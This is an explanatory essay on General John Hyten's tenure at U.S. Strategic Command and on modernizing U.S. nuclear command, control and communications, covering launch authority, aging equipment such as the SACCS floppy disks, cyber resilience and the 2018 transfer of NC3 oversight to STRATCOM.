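# General John Hyten on Modernizing U.S. Nuclear Command, Control and Communications, 2016–2019

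## How a U.S. nuclear order is made and sent, and Hyten's part in it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, command posts, networks and procedures that warn of an attack and carry the president's orders to nuclear forces. Those forces, known as the triad, are missiles in underground silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Without NC3, a president could not dependably use these weapons or stop someone else from using them.

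The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Several military services and commands own parts of it, and many of the parts are old. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the standard for the whole system as "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. These demands conflict, since most things that make a weapon easier to fire also make it easier to fire wrongly.

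General John Hyten commanded U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which operates U.S. nuclear forces, from November 2016 to November 2019. He studied engineering and applied sciences at Harvard, joined the Air Force in 1981 and made his career in space systems. In 2004, as a colonel, he wrote a paper on the weaponization of space. He headed Air Force Space Command before STRATCOM, and left STRATCOM to become vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In *Military Assessment of Nuclear Weapons Requirements*, Hyten (2017) told Congress that STRATCOM's mission was to detect and deter strategic attacks and to give the president "flexible response options if deterrence fails". From 2018 the STRATCOM commander was also responsible for the condition of NC3 as a whole.

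### From a launch to a warning

If another country fired a long-range missile at the United States, satellites would detect the infrared signal of its engines within minutes of liftoff. Later in the flight, radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland would track the missile and help show where it was going. Staff in the command centers would then have to judge whether North America was under attack.

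The warning network is used constantly. Hyten told Congress in March 2017, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Military Assessment of Nuclear Deterrence Requirements* (2017), that it runs every time anyone anywhere launches a missile. He and his staff had been up most of the previous Sunday night watching North Korean Scuds, short-range missiles that did not threaten North America. That September, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis was visiting STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska when North Korea launched another missile. Hyten recalled, in the Halifax International Security Forum's *Nukes* (2017), that the two men sat side by side and watched it take off, fly and come down.

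A warning system can miss an attack or report one that isn't happening. If it misses an attack, the president loses the chance to act before the warheads land, and may also lose the silo-based missiles and part of the command system. A false alarm may be worse. According to the Congressional Research Service's account of launch authority, some analysts argue that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, any of which could have started a global nuclear war if a president had acted on it in time.

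### The conference

If the warning looks real, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders. According to an earlier version of the same briefing, by the Congressional Research Service (2021), the STRATCOM commander explains the options to the president, which was Hyten's role when he held that post.

Hyten gave his fullest public description of the call in a November 2018 talk at Harvard, recorded in U.S. Strategic Command's *John F. Kennedy, Jr. Forum* (2018). He said the secretary of state would also be on the call. The president would ask Hyten for a recommendation, which he would give directly, though he had a staff of experts to draw on. He would walk the president through a "very, very complicated set of options", not all of them nuclear. Hyten said he hated the "escalation ladder", the idea in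 deterrence theory that a conflict escalates in steps, and told his planners to bring him options that got the country off it.

Hyten said the hardest part was doing this over a telephone or radio, because he would have to explain everything in plain English to someone who does not use military acronyms. He said using too many of them in meetings with the president was "not very pleasant for me". His wife had largely broken him of the habit by calling out "What's that mean?" from the audience at his speeches.

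Most commanders delegate operations to subordinates, but Hyten could not delegate his part in a nuclear order, so he had to be reachable at every moment, including on stage at Harvard. He said the equipment for this had once filled a backpack and was now a small phone.

The conference depends on command posts that can find the president and keep everyone connected. The main ones are the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and STRATCOM's Global Operations Center in Nebraska. Both are at fixed locations that an enemy knows, so the military also keeps two kinds of aircraft, the E-4B and the E-6B, that can serve as flying command posts. If all of these failed, the president would have to decide without advice or information, or would be unable to send out a decision.

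### The decision

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces the written rule to NSC-30, a paper the National Security Council adopted in 1948, and notes that the Defense Department reaffirmed the rule in 2024. The Congressional Research Service treats the authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, while Knight-Boyle finds that it rests largely on policy tradition, with the Constitution usually cited in support. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start Nuclear War* says the rule was meant in part to keep a rogue commander, or a mistake in a silo or aboard a submarine or bomber, from starting a war.

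At his confirmation hearing in September 2016, Hyten said that his job would be to give advice and that the authority to order a launch lay with the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). He repeated this at Harvard, saying of the president that "only he can decide what to do". He also ruled out giving the decision to a machine.

A military aide who stays close to the president carries a case, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president picks one or, if there is time, asks STRATCOM to draw up another. He must then identify himself to officers at the Pentagon, or the military will not accept the order as genuine. He does this with codes from a card, the "biscuit", that he is supposed to carry at all times, but the card can go missing. Knight-Boyle recounts that after Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital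 staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI later recovered it from a trash can.

### The message and the crews

The order then travels as an emergency action message, a short coded message to missile crews, submarines and bombers. Secure phone lines, undersea cables, satellites and aircraft can all carry it. The duplication is deliberate, because if an attacker cut every path, crews with working weapons would never receive the order. Cortino and Murphy note that experts often question how many of these links would survive a nuclear attack. Crews also need a way to tell a genuine order from a forged one, because acting on a forgery would break the "never" half of the always/never rule.

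The crews' next steps differ by weapon. Day to day, the silo-based missiles are aimed at the open ocean, a practice the United States and Russia adopted in 1994 to guard against accidental launch, so crews have to retarget them before firing. A bomber can take off early in a crisis and fly for hours, and the president can call it back. Hyten described locating a submarine on patrol as practically impossible for an adversary. If crews at one base could not act, the other legs of the triad could still respond, and Hyten gave this as his reason for wanting to keep all three.

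### How many minutes

At Harvard, the moderator asked Hyten how anyone could fit such a process into 20 or 30 minutes. Hyten replied that people misunderstood this part of his business. He said that only a mass attack from Russia would leave just a few minutes, and that "every other scenario actually has lots of time".

Hyten gave an exercise from the previous administration as an example. The scenario was classified, but he had listened to the tape several times. By his count, Defense Secretary Ash Carter told the president in the exercise at least ten times that he did not have to decide right now and could call another commander or find out what was going on. Hyten reasoned that a smaller attack might do terrible damage but still leave the United States able to answer with overwhelming force, so the president could wait without losing the ability to respond.

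General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had sounded much less relaxed at the March 2017 hearing. When a congressman asked him what could give a president more time, Selva answered that physics sets the limit. He said the time available depends on when the sensors detect a launch and how long it takes to establish what it is, and a missile has to cross a radar's field of view before anyone can call it an attack on the United States. Better and more widely spread sensors would help somewhat, he said, but "I don't believe the physics let us give him much more time". He thought the military owed the president a set of options to think through beforehand.

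In a digest of the hearing, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, contrasted Selva's answer with Hyten's denial that U.S. forces are on "hair trigger alert". The two generals disagree less than this contrast implies. Selva was talking about launch on warning, which means firing the silo-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. He was considering an enemy attempt to destroy that whole force, which is the case Hyten made an exception for. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. The Congressional Research Service reports that, according to some analysts, detection, assessment and launch procedures would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide.

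Still, Hyten's rule oversimplifies the situations it would have to cover. It classifies attacks by size and origin, but a president does not know the size of an attack in its first minutes. An attack can also be urgent without being massive. A few missiles fired from a nearby submarine at Washington and the main command posts could threaten the president's ability to give any order, and the Congressional Research Service ranks damage to the command system above the loss of weapons as a reason for haste.

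But even a mass attack may not force a decision in minutes. Hyten told the same Harvard audience that no adversary could take out all three legs of the triad. If he was right, a president could ride out the attack and retaliate later with submarines, provided the command system survived. The few minutes matter most to a president who wants to launch the silo-based missiles before they are destroyed. Critics of prompt launch want to remove that pressure because it could lead a president to start a war over a false alarm. Defenders reply that the president is always free to wait, and that no president or adviser is likely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack.

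The critics fear that a president will authorize a launch, properly and in good faith, on a warning that turns out to be wrong. Hyten's "hair trigger" answer does not really address that fear. He pointed to the safeguards against unauthorized use and to constant exercises ensuring that only the president can authorize a launch.

### An illegal order

Hyten made his best-known statement about his role on November 18, 2017, at the Halifax International Security Forum, a defense conference in Canada. Days earlier, General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, had implied to a Senate committee that a commander could push back against a president. The moderator, Steve Clemons of *The Atlantic*, asked Hyten whether he had thought about that conversation.

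Hyten had, and the question seemed to annoy him. "I think some people think we're stupid," he said. He had trained in the law of armed conflict every year for 36 years, and he listed its principles of necessity, distinction (between military targets and civilians), proportionality and the avoidance of unnecessary suffering. For two decades, the standard example in that training had been William Calley, the Army officer convicted over the massacre of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai. Hyten said that anyone who carries out an unlawful order can go to prison for life, whether the order involves nuclear weapons or small arms.

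Hyten then described the process, which he called "not that complicated." He gives the president advice, and the president tells him what to do. When Clemons suggested "You say no" as the response to an illegal order, Hyten did not repeat the word "no." He answered, "I'm going to say, Mr. President, it's illegal." The president would then ask what would be legal, and STRATCOM would come up with a mix of options.

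This is weaker than a promise to refuse, but it does establish that a serving commander publicly accepted a legal duty to object and had discussed the matter with his staff. The exchange he described goes well only because the president cooperates. Hyten did not say what he would do if the president heard the objection and repeated the order. According to a commentary published with the Halifax International Security Forum (2017) transcript, in an online archive entry begun by the historian Alex Wellerstein, his answer has the same ambiguities as Kehler's testimony, and it is unclear how often and how formally STRATCOM's leaders had really discussed such a case.

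Kehler has written that military officers must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority. The president may seek advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The Congressional Research Service judges that legal doubts are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal, which is close to what Hyten described. His objection would probably matter most if the United States were considering using nuclear weapons first, because there would be time to discuss the law, and least in the few minutes available to respond to a mass attack.

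A lawful order can still be unwise. Hyten could recommend against such an order, but nothing he said at Halifax suggests that he could do more. The law of armed conflict is the only legal barrier to a president using nuclear weapons first. Members of Congress have proposed others, including the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025. Another bill would require the secretary of defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war.

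## Old equipment, floppy disks and the problem of replacing them

On March 8, 2017, four months after taking command, Hyten told the House Armed Services Committee that NC3 was "my biggest concern" of everything STRATCOM had to modernize. He could see the plans for a new submarine, bomber and land-based missile coming together. He said NC3 still worked very effectively, calling it "very resilient, robust, and ancient", but that its age made it very hard to replace.

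The line is usually quoted as "robust, resilient, and ancient", the word order in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear C3 Upgrade Tops Modernization Priority List*. It comes from the 2017 House hearing, but is easy to misdate because Hyten also testified in March 2018, at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Strategic Command* (2018).

### What was wearing out

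A few weeks before the House hearing, Hyten went down into a missile site at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, where a sign dated the structure to 1963. The command equipment around the missiles also went back to the 1960s, though the Air Force had modernized it in the 1970s and extended its life several times since. Hyten expected this infrastructure to be a bigger challenge than the missile itself.

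Equipment outside the silos was also old. In his written statement for the hearing, Hyten described the older communication links to bombers and command aircraft as "increasingly unreliable and in desperate need of modernization". The Milstar communications satellites were more than ten years past their design life. The flying command posts were aging too. Don Bacon, a congressman who had once served aboard them, asked whether STRATCOM could go back to operating them around the clock. Hyten said it could, but he did not know whether the planes would last one month or four.

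Another congressman, Michael Turner, picked out the words "unreliable" and "desperate". He asked what adversaries would think of a deterrent whose commander described it this way in public. Hyten replied that the warning system worked every time, and that his main concern was how fragile the architecture would be in ten years.

Turner took words that Hyten had written about particular links and applied them to the whole command system. Both of Hyten's descriptions can be true, because NC3 duplicates its links and can stay connected when some fail. But each failure reduces the spare capacity that the country would need in a war.

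Hyten gave his strongest evidence for the old system on February 26, 2019, when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that in two years and three months he had not once lost contact with the nuclear force. He asked the senators whether they could imagine any other electronic system with such a record. The record is good evidence that the system was well maintained and had enough duplication for peacetime, but much weaker evidence of how well it would work once an enemy began jamming radios and destroying satellites and command posts.

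Hyten then admitted to the senators that he could not really explain why the system was so reliable, because its builders had put it together 50 years earlier out of different kinds of pathways and structures. That makes it harder to replace, since engineers cannot easily specify a successor to a system whose strengths nobody can fully explain.

Hyten's deadline was also vaguer than it sounded. In March 2017 he said the danger point was ten years away, and specifically not 2035. In February 2019 he said the old equipment would need replacing in "about a decade". That moved the deadline from about 2027 to about 2029, so it was probably a round estimate and not an engineering calculation. At the Senate hearing between those two statements, he said that new command and control would be ready in the 2030s, along with the new submarines and weapons. If the trouble was due around 2027, that left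 a gap of several years before the replacement.

The services were modernizing parts of the system one at a time. The *Statement of John E. Hyten* (2018) to the Senate lists newer satellites to replace Milstar, new communications equipment for the E-4B and E-6B aircraft, and very-low-frequency radios for the bombers. In written answers after the 2017 hearing, General Selva estimated NC3 investment at $20.4 billion for 2017 to 2026. The new land-based missile would cost $13.2 billion over the same period, though most of the spending on it was due later.

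### The floppy disks

The best-known pieces of old equipment in NC3 were the 8-inch floppy disks in the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), which each held about a megabyte at most. SACCS is a messaging network, one of several that can carry a presidential launch order to the missile crews. It ran on the IBM Series/1, a small computer from the 1970s.

The television program *60 Minutes* made the disks famous in 2014. In May 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, included SACCS in a report on outdated government computers. Popular Science's *Yes, The Pentagon Still Uses Floppy Disks For Nuclear Launches* quotes the auditors as saying that SACCS coordinates the "operational functions" of nuclear forces such as missiles and bombers.

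Journalists often overstated the equipment's age. Reisinger (2016) was headlined *America's Nukes Are Protected by 50-Year-Old Floppy Disks*. In 2019, Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye* dated the use of the disks back more than 50 years, and Comeau (2019), in *Air Force Finally Upgrades Nuclear Launch System… From Floppy Disks*, did the same for the computers. These figures can't be right, because IBM released the first floppy disks in 1971 and the Series/1 computer in 1976.

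The Air Force stopped using the disks in June 2019. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, who commanded the squadron responsible for SACCS, announced the change that October, as Insinna reported in *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*. The replacement was a "highly secure solid state digital storage solution", which means memory chips with no moving parts. He did not announce new computers, and the SACCS network stayed in service. The change did not upgrade the aircraft, satellites or radio links that Hyten had written about in 2017.

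Hyten talked about floppy disks at the March 2017 hearing. The committee's chairman, Mac Thornberry, asked whether the country might be better off keeping 1960s technology that nobody could hack. Hyten said he had asked the same question and found two answers. The first was that new equipment could give the president and the secretary of defense a better picture of events and so help them make better decisions. The second was that nobody could rebuild the old equipment. "You can't build 8-inch floppy disk drives," he said. "You can't buy those things anymore." He did not mention SACCS by name.

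### Does age keep attackers out?

Hyten largely agreed with the premise of Thornberry's question. He told the same hearing that engineers building a system in the 1960s, before anyone had heard of "cyber", had given it "an amazing amount of cybersecurity" without trying. In 2019 he called the cyber threats to the old system "fairly minimal". STRATCOM saw thousands or even millions of attempts a day to get into its networks, some perhaps by people who were just curious, but much of the nuclear side was "closed off to the world".

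Rossi, not Hyten, made the best-known version of the argument, which is that nobody can hack a system without an IP address, the number that identifies a device on the internet and similar networks.

The system's age and isolation do protect it from the most common attacks. A hacker overseas cannot find an isolated computer by scanning the internet, guess its passwords or send it ransomware. Malware written for modern machines would not run on a Series/1, and anyone writing malware for a Series/1 would need one to test it on. These obstacles would stop most criminals and make an attack slower and more expensive for a foreign intelligence service.

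But an attacker can also reach a computer through the spare parts, test equipment and storage media that people bring to it. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, reached machines with no internet connection, probably on USB drives. A floppy disk could also carry malicious code, as could a solid-state replacement if technicians load data onto it from elsewhere. An insider could do the damage directly. Hyten conceded to Thornberry that no network is fully closed, because a person is always involved somewhere.

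Isolation also doesn't stop an enemy from jamming a radio or bombing a relay station, and it can't correct bad information from other systems. If someone planted a false report of an attack in the warning network, the president might send a genuine order in response, and SACCS would deliver it as designed.

The protection also fades as the services modernize, because every new satellite terminal or digital radio brings modern software into a system whose security partly depended on not having any. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a 2026 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, says that digital technology has made nuclear forces more effective but may also have made them vulnerable. The article also describes wide disagreement among experts about the consequences. Some expect these connections to make rivals more careful in a crisis, and others expect them to create ways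 for a war to start that neither side intended.

Old equipment becomes harder to maintain in ways that a budget may not show. Once a part is out of production, each breakdown uses up some of the remaining stock. Technicians who know the equipment retire, and their replacements have to learn skills that they can use almost nowhere else. Hyten also worried about morale. He used to telephone missile crews on holidays, and by 2017 he found them in much better spirits than when he had left the nuclear force in 2009, but he feared that this would not last unless they got 21st-century equipment.

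Hyten's successor at STRATCOM, Admiral Charles Richard, reached a similar judgment. According to ExecutiveGov's *STRATCOM Commander Adm. Charles Richard*, he assured senators that NC3 was resilient and secure but said he had to move it out of "legacy modes of operation" to keep up with the threat. The system's age protects it, but the military cannot renew that protection once the parts run out.

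### So many paths that nobody could block them

In 2017 Hyten thought the lesson of the 1960s was to divide a network into sections so that an intruder could not move between them. By 2019 he was more ambitious, telling senators that he wanted a number of message pathways "so nearly infinite" that no enemy could locate a message or stop it, according to Exchange Monitor's *STRATCOM Seeking Aid From Industry to Protect Next NC3 System*. He had spent six months on the question, visiting companies and federally funded research centers, and industry had submitted ideas the week before the hearing.

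At the Space Symposium in Colorado Springs that April, Hyten said he wanted the nuclear command and control network of 2050 and beyond to combine military and commercial systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hyten* (2019). The president and the military rely today on what *Infinite Paths for Nuclear Command, Control* calls a "highly protected and certified point-to-point communication system", in which messages travel over dedicated links.

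The proposal relies on having many possible routes for a message and concealing which one it will take. An enemy would not know where to intercept the message, and even after finding many of the routes would still have to block all of them.

An example with invented figures shows how much additional paths could help. If an attack has a 50 percent chance of blocking any one path, and blocking one does not affect the others, each added path halves the chance that all of them fail. That chance is about 3 percent with five paths and about one in a million with 20.

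Now suppose that all the paths run the same software, and that there is a 5 percent chance the enemy has found a flaw that shuts down every copy at once. The message fails if the enemy has found the flaw, or if it has not but blocks every path separately. For *n* paths, the chance of failure is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5ⁿ.

| Number of paths | Chance that all fail if the paths are independent | Chance that all fail if they share a software flaw |
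|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

If all the paths share a 5 percent risk of failing together, the military cannot bring the chance of total failure below 5 percent by adding more of them. Five unrelated links would be more reliable than a thousand running the same software. Splitting the 20 paths evenly between two programs, each with a separate 5 percent risk, would cut the chance of total failure from 5 percent to about 0.26 percent.

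Communication paths can share more than software. *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that cellular towers connect to the wider telephone system through networks on the ground. A mobile call and a landline call may therefore depend on the same cable, even though they look like separate routes. Commercial systems can also share power supplies, data centers and suppliers. Hyten's plan to use these systems would add many paths, but probably far fewer independent ones.

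A message may have thousands of routes across the United States but still depend on a few radio links to reach a submerged submarine, because most radio signals barely penetrate seawater. At the sending end, the president still needs a working connection to the network.

More paths make a genuine order more likely to arrive, but they could also give an enemy more places to insert a false one. The usual remedy is to encrypt and authenticate the message itself, so that the crew can check it without trusting the network that carried it. This would let an order travel safely over commercial equipment. But every path would then share the authentication system, creating the same weakness as shared software. A flaw in that system could let through a forged order or block a real one.

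Hyten's proposal is still reasonable, because an enemy can map and target a small number of fixed links. It would work best if it applied his earlier lesson about separate sections, with groups of paths that used different software, equipment and suppliers. That would be difficult to arrange in a system with so many owners. Two services could unknowingly buy products containing the same commercial code, and only someone with a view of the whole network would probably notice.

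## Putting one commander in charge of the whole system

Before 2018 no single commander or office was responsible for making the parts of NC3 work together. The Air Force was responsible for 70 percent of the Defense Department's NC3 systems, with 62 component systems, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Navy, other commands and several defense agencies had the rest. Each service bought its own equipment on its own schedule, from a budget that also had to pay for fighters, ships and other needs.

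This causes trouble because a communications link needs working equipment at both ends. The first of the AEHF satellites, which replaced Milstar, was launched in August 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, told Congress in February 2024 that all the satellites were in place but that the terminals for command posts were only "nearing fully-fielded status". In an older audit, quoted in the magazine's *GAO: Nuclear Control Modernization Deficiencies Remain*, the GAO found that development of the terminals for bombers was also several years behind. The office buying satellites can do its job well while another office, with other priorities, runs late on the terminals.

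In the defense act for fiscal year 2014, Congress created a council to oversee the communications systems that serve national leaders, including NC3. Four years later, the Pentagon's leaders still thought that no one was in charge of NC3.

### The 2018 handover

The Trump administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of U.S. nuclear policy, in February 2018. Hyten summed it up that month in *Nuclear Posture Review Discussion at National Defense University* (2018). The reviewers had found U.S. nuclear forces strong enough for present threats but possibly not for future ones, and they called for initiatives to strengthen NC3. He said NC3 was Defense Secretary Mattis's "number one focus point" in STRATCOM's work.

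Mattis also ordered a months-long review of how the department managed NC3. He did so because he was concerned that the system had no integrated governance structure, according to Edwards (2018), in *Stratcom Chief Gen. John Hyten to Oversee Nuclear Command, Control, Comms Systems*.

Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM's Hyten On B-21, Columbia Class, NC3* reported that by April, Hyten had sent the operational requirements for the next generation of NC3 to General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. But STRATCOM was not yet responsible for making everyone's equipment work together.

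Hyten made his new role public on July 13, 2018, at a conference of the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank. According to Inside Defense, he said Mattis had recently made him the sole person responsible for overseeing NC3. Members of Congress negotiating that year's defense bill wrote that they expected the change to bring "clear improvements in lines of authority and decision-making."

Hyten had until the end of August to give Mattis a plan for carrying out the change. On August 1 he told reporters he still had issues to work out. He expected STRATCOM's headquarters to gain staff and some of the new capability to be "virtual", but he would not say how many people he needed.

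The plan led to a new office at STRATCOM, the NC3 Enterprise Center. STRATCOM declared the center's initial operational capability on April 3, 2019, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Declares IOC for New Nuclear C3 Enterprise Center*. This meant the center could begin some, but not all, of its work. Hyten left STRATCOM seven months later, so most of the center's work has taken place under his successors.

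### Responsibility without the money

Hyten described the division of powers at the August 1 press roundtable (U.S. Strategic Command, 2018). STRATCOM would take operations, requirements, and systems engineering and integration, which meant overseeing the running of the network, saying what new equipment had to do, and making sure that separately built systems worked as one. The under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment, the civilian who oversees weapons buying, would take the budget and acquisition. The services would keep building the systems.

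Hyten said this split was very important to him. "I'm a combatant commander," he explained. "I'm not an acquisition person." He wanted someone with an acquisition background to be responsible for buying, and he did not want to expand his command to do it.

There are good reasons for that choice. Managing dozens of large contracts takes a staff trained in cost estimating and contract law, and a STRATCOM commander already has to be available at all times to advise the president. If STRATCOM bought everything NC3 depends on, it would also be buying a good deal of equipment that other commands use. AEHF satellites carry messages for both conventional and nuclear forces, and some warning radars also serve missile defense.

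The drawback is that STRATCOM cannot make a service spend money. If the Air Force is over budget and decides to delay a new bomber radio by two years, STRATCOM can point out that the radio has to be ready at the same time as a new satellite, which would otherwise have no radios to communicate with. But it can't pay for the radio or replace the program's manager.

In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 2025 (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*), Correll, STRATCOM's deputy commander and the nominee to lead it, said that the center usually reaches consensus with the services. If it can't, the STRATCOM commander can take the dispute to the oversight council that Congress created, and from there to the deputy secretary of defense, who decides.

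That is a real power, because a commander who says a delay endangers the president's link to nuclear forces is hard to ignore. But it probably works best for a few large disputes. A deputy secretary cannot resolve every six-month delay in 250 systems, even though many small delays can together do as much damage as a large one.

STRATCOM also sets engineering standards and helps certify that equipment is fit for operations. In principle it could reject a radio that did not meet the standard, but crews would then have to keep using the old one. That would hurt STRATCOM at least as much as the service that bought the new radio.

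Senator Deb Fischer described the resulting division of responsibility at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on United States Strategic Command* (2025). She said that the services have to get their new submarine, bomber and missile programs back on schedule, while STRATCOM has to mitigate the risks of any delay. The same is true of NC3, which she called the "fourth leg of the triad".

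### Hyten's case for speed

Hyten thought the United States had become too slow at building weapons of any kind. In his National Defense University speech, he blamed the budget, requirements, acquisition and testing processes and a risk-averse culture, and said that fixing only one of them would not work. He complained that program managers spent most of their time in the Pentagon asking for approvals when they should have been in the factories. He also said he and three of his experts could write the requirements for a new missile or warning satellite without "three years of analysis".

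His favorite comparison was with the Minuteman, the missile the United States began putting in silos in the 1960s. In his Harvard talk, as transcribed by U.S. Strategic Command, he said that General Bernard Schriever had developed it in five years and deployed 800 of them for $2 billion, or about $17 billion in 2018 money. Estimates for its replacement, now called Sentinel, were $84 billion to $100 billion for 400 missiles, with the first ready in 2029 and the last in 2035. By these figures, each new missile would cost $210 million to $250 million, compared with about $21 million for a Minuteman. Hyten said the country had lost the ability to understand and take risks.

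The comparison makes Sentinel look even worse because Hyten assumed it needed less construction. Schriever had to build all the infrastructure and command equipment, he said, and "most of that stuff already exists". But a year earlier Hyten had told Congress that he expected the infrastructure to be a bigger challenge than the missile, which proved more accurate. *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton, Commander, United States Strategic Command* (2025) describes Sentinel as replacing every part of the old system. The work includes hundreds of construction projects and thousands of miles of fiber-optic cable across five states.

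Sentinel has since fallen behind even the schedule that Hyten thought too slow. In 2024 its rising costs triggered a review under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which makes the Pentagon justify continuing a program whose costs have risen past set limits. During the review the program lost its approval for full development. The Air Force now expects the missile in the early 2030s and hoped to regain the approval by the end of 2026, according to Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*. This supports Hyten's complaint about slow programs but also suggests he underestimated how much of the delay would come from construction and cabling.

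At the August roundtable, Hyten used invented numbers to show reporters how to save time. Suppose STRATCOM requires a weapon to be accurate to within 5,000 meters, and the contractor says that at 6,000 meters it could do without a fancy guidance system, saving a year and $300 million. If the weapon could still do its job, Hyten said, "I'll trade that requirement off right now." If it couldn't, he would keep the requirement and accept the cost.

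He said officers had made such trades all the time when he was young. About 20 years earlier, the military had moved to a system where operators wrote the requirements and developers simply had to meet them. He wanted operators to rejoin the discussion, and stressed that this did not change anyone's authority.

The idea is sound for a missile, where a little less accuracy may not matter, but it is harder to apply to a communications network. If a contractor saves a year by giving a bomber's radio a slightly different message format from the command post's, the link between them stops working. Whoever agrees to relax a requirement must first know which other systems depend on it. This is the strongest argument for giving requirements and integration to the same commander, as Mattis did.

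Hyten's tolerance for failed tests also has limits here. He praised SpaceX for the first flight of its Falcon Heavy rocket, which reached space although its central booster missed its landing. Engineers can let a prototype radio fail, but they can't switch off the working network while they investigate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* quotes Chris Adams, an executive at the defense contractor Northrop Grumman, who compared replacing NC3 to crossing playground rings, where a child takes hold of the next ring before letting go of the last.

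### What the change has achieved

Progress has been slow even on requirements, which STRATCOM controls more directly than it controls spending. In 2018 Hyten said that three people could write requirements at a table. Seven years later, in March 2025, Cotton reported that the command had published three requirements documents for next-generation NC3 in the past year and expected to publish six more in fiscal year 2025. These "initial capabilities documents" describe what the military needs before anyone chooses what to build, so STRATCOM was still at an early stage of writing requirements. The documents may cover different subjects from the requirements that Hyten sent to Dunford in 2018.

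The replacement of the E-6B aircraft is a better test of whether anyone is looking after the whole system. The E-6B relays orders to submarines for the Navy and serves STRATCOM as a flying command post, known as Looking Glass, from which a crew can launch the silo-based missiles. The Navy is buying a new aircraft, the E-130J, which will do only the submarine job.

That left Looking Glass without a successor. In 2025 Cotton said that a study would help determine its future. The Air Force announced in December that it would meet with companies about a program called Looking Glass-Next, and Congress restricted some of the service's funds until it submitted a plan for buying the aircraft. The Navy expects to keep the E-6B flying until fiscal year 2038, so there is still time to replace it. But Mattis's change was supposed to prevent this sort of gap between two services, and it took pressure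 from Congress to help close it.

Responsibility for warning of an attack has also been split between two commands since Hyten's time. STRATCOM is still responsible for the integrity of the warning system, but U.S. Space Command, which the Pentagon re-established in 2019, has taken over the sensors and the center that handles missile warnings. When senators asked how he would prevent gaps between the two commands, Correll promised rigorous oversight and end-to-end testing. STRATCOM's commander has no budget for the system and can do little more than advocate for proper funding, which Correll said he would do.

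In April 2024 the Pentagon awarded Sierra Nevada Corporation a contract to replace the E-4B flying command post. It requested $1.8 billion for that work in fiscal year 2026 and another $1.3 billion for the satellites that will eventually follow AEHF. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that sustaining and modernizing NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. In June 2025 the GAO pointed to possible cost and schedule problems in some NC3 programs, and it has recommended that the Pentagon give Congress more information about them.

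Critics still see a divided system. In October 2024, Peter Hays of CSIS and the consultant Sarah Mineiro wrote for the Atlantic Council that important improvements to NC3 "have been fragmented", despite warnings from senior officials. In 2026, Cortino and Murphy still listed governance and oversight among its challenges.

STRATCOM has a different view. Correll told senators that one commander was now responsible for finding gaps, setting requirements and developing capabilities. He said these responsibilities were "previously dispersed throughout the Department" and that bringing them together made for "a more focused effort".

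Both descriptions are largely accurate, because the critics are talking about improvements and Correll about responsibilities. The Pentagon has centralized decisions about what NC3 needs, but the services still buy the systems separately. Correll said in his answers that the services and support agencies "retain their responsibility" for providing them. He also described Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and silo-based missiles, as his single point of contact for 68 percent of nuclear command and control systems. Having one contact helps with coordination, but the Air Force's share is about what it was before the change.

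It is hard to say how much worse things would have gone without the transfer. Sentinel's troubles, for instance, came mostly from outside NC3. But evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that Hyten's arrangement has been better at identifying gaps than at closing them.

An obvious remedy would be to give the center its own money, and senators asked Correll whether it should have a limited power to buy systems, or to test ideas that the services would not normally take up. Like Hyten, he did not want it to buy anything, but he wanted more say over which new technologies the department tries out.

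Congress took a more modest step in the defense act for fiscal year 2024. It created a "unified major force program" for NC3, a budget category that brings together spending from across the Defense Department, and required a yearly assessment of that spending. If the Air Force cuts a radio to pay for something else, the cut should now be easier to spot, but STRATCOM still has to persuade someone to reverse it.

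Correll credited money from Congress for "tremendous strides" in cybersecurity over the previous two years. In January 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General opened an audit of how well the department is reducing cybersecurity risks to its most exposed NC3 systems (*Project Announcement*, 2026).

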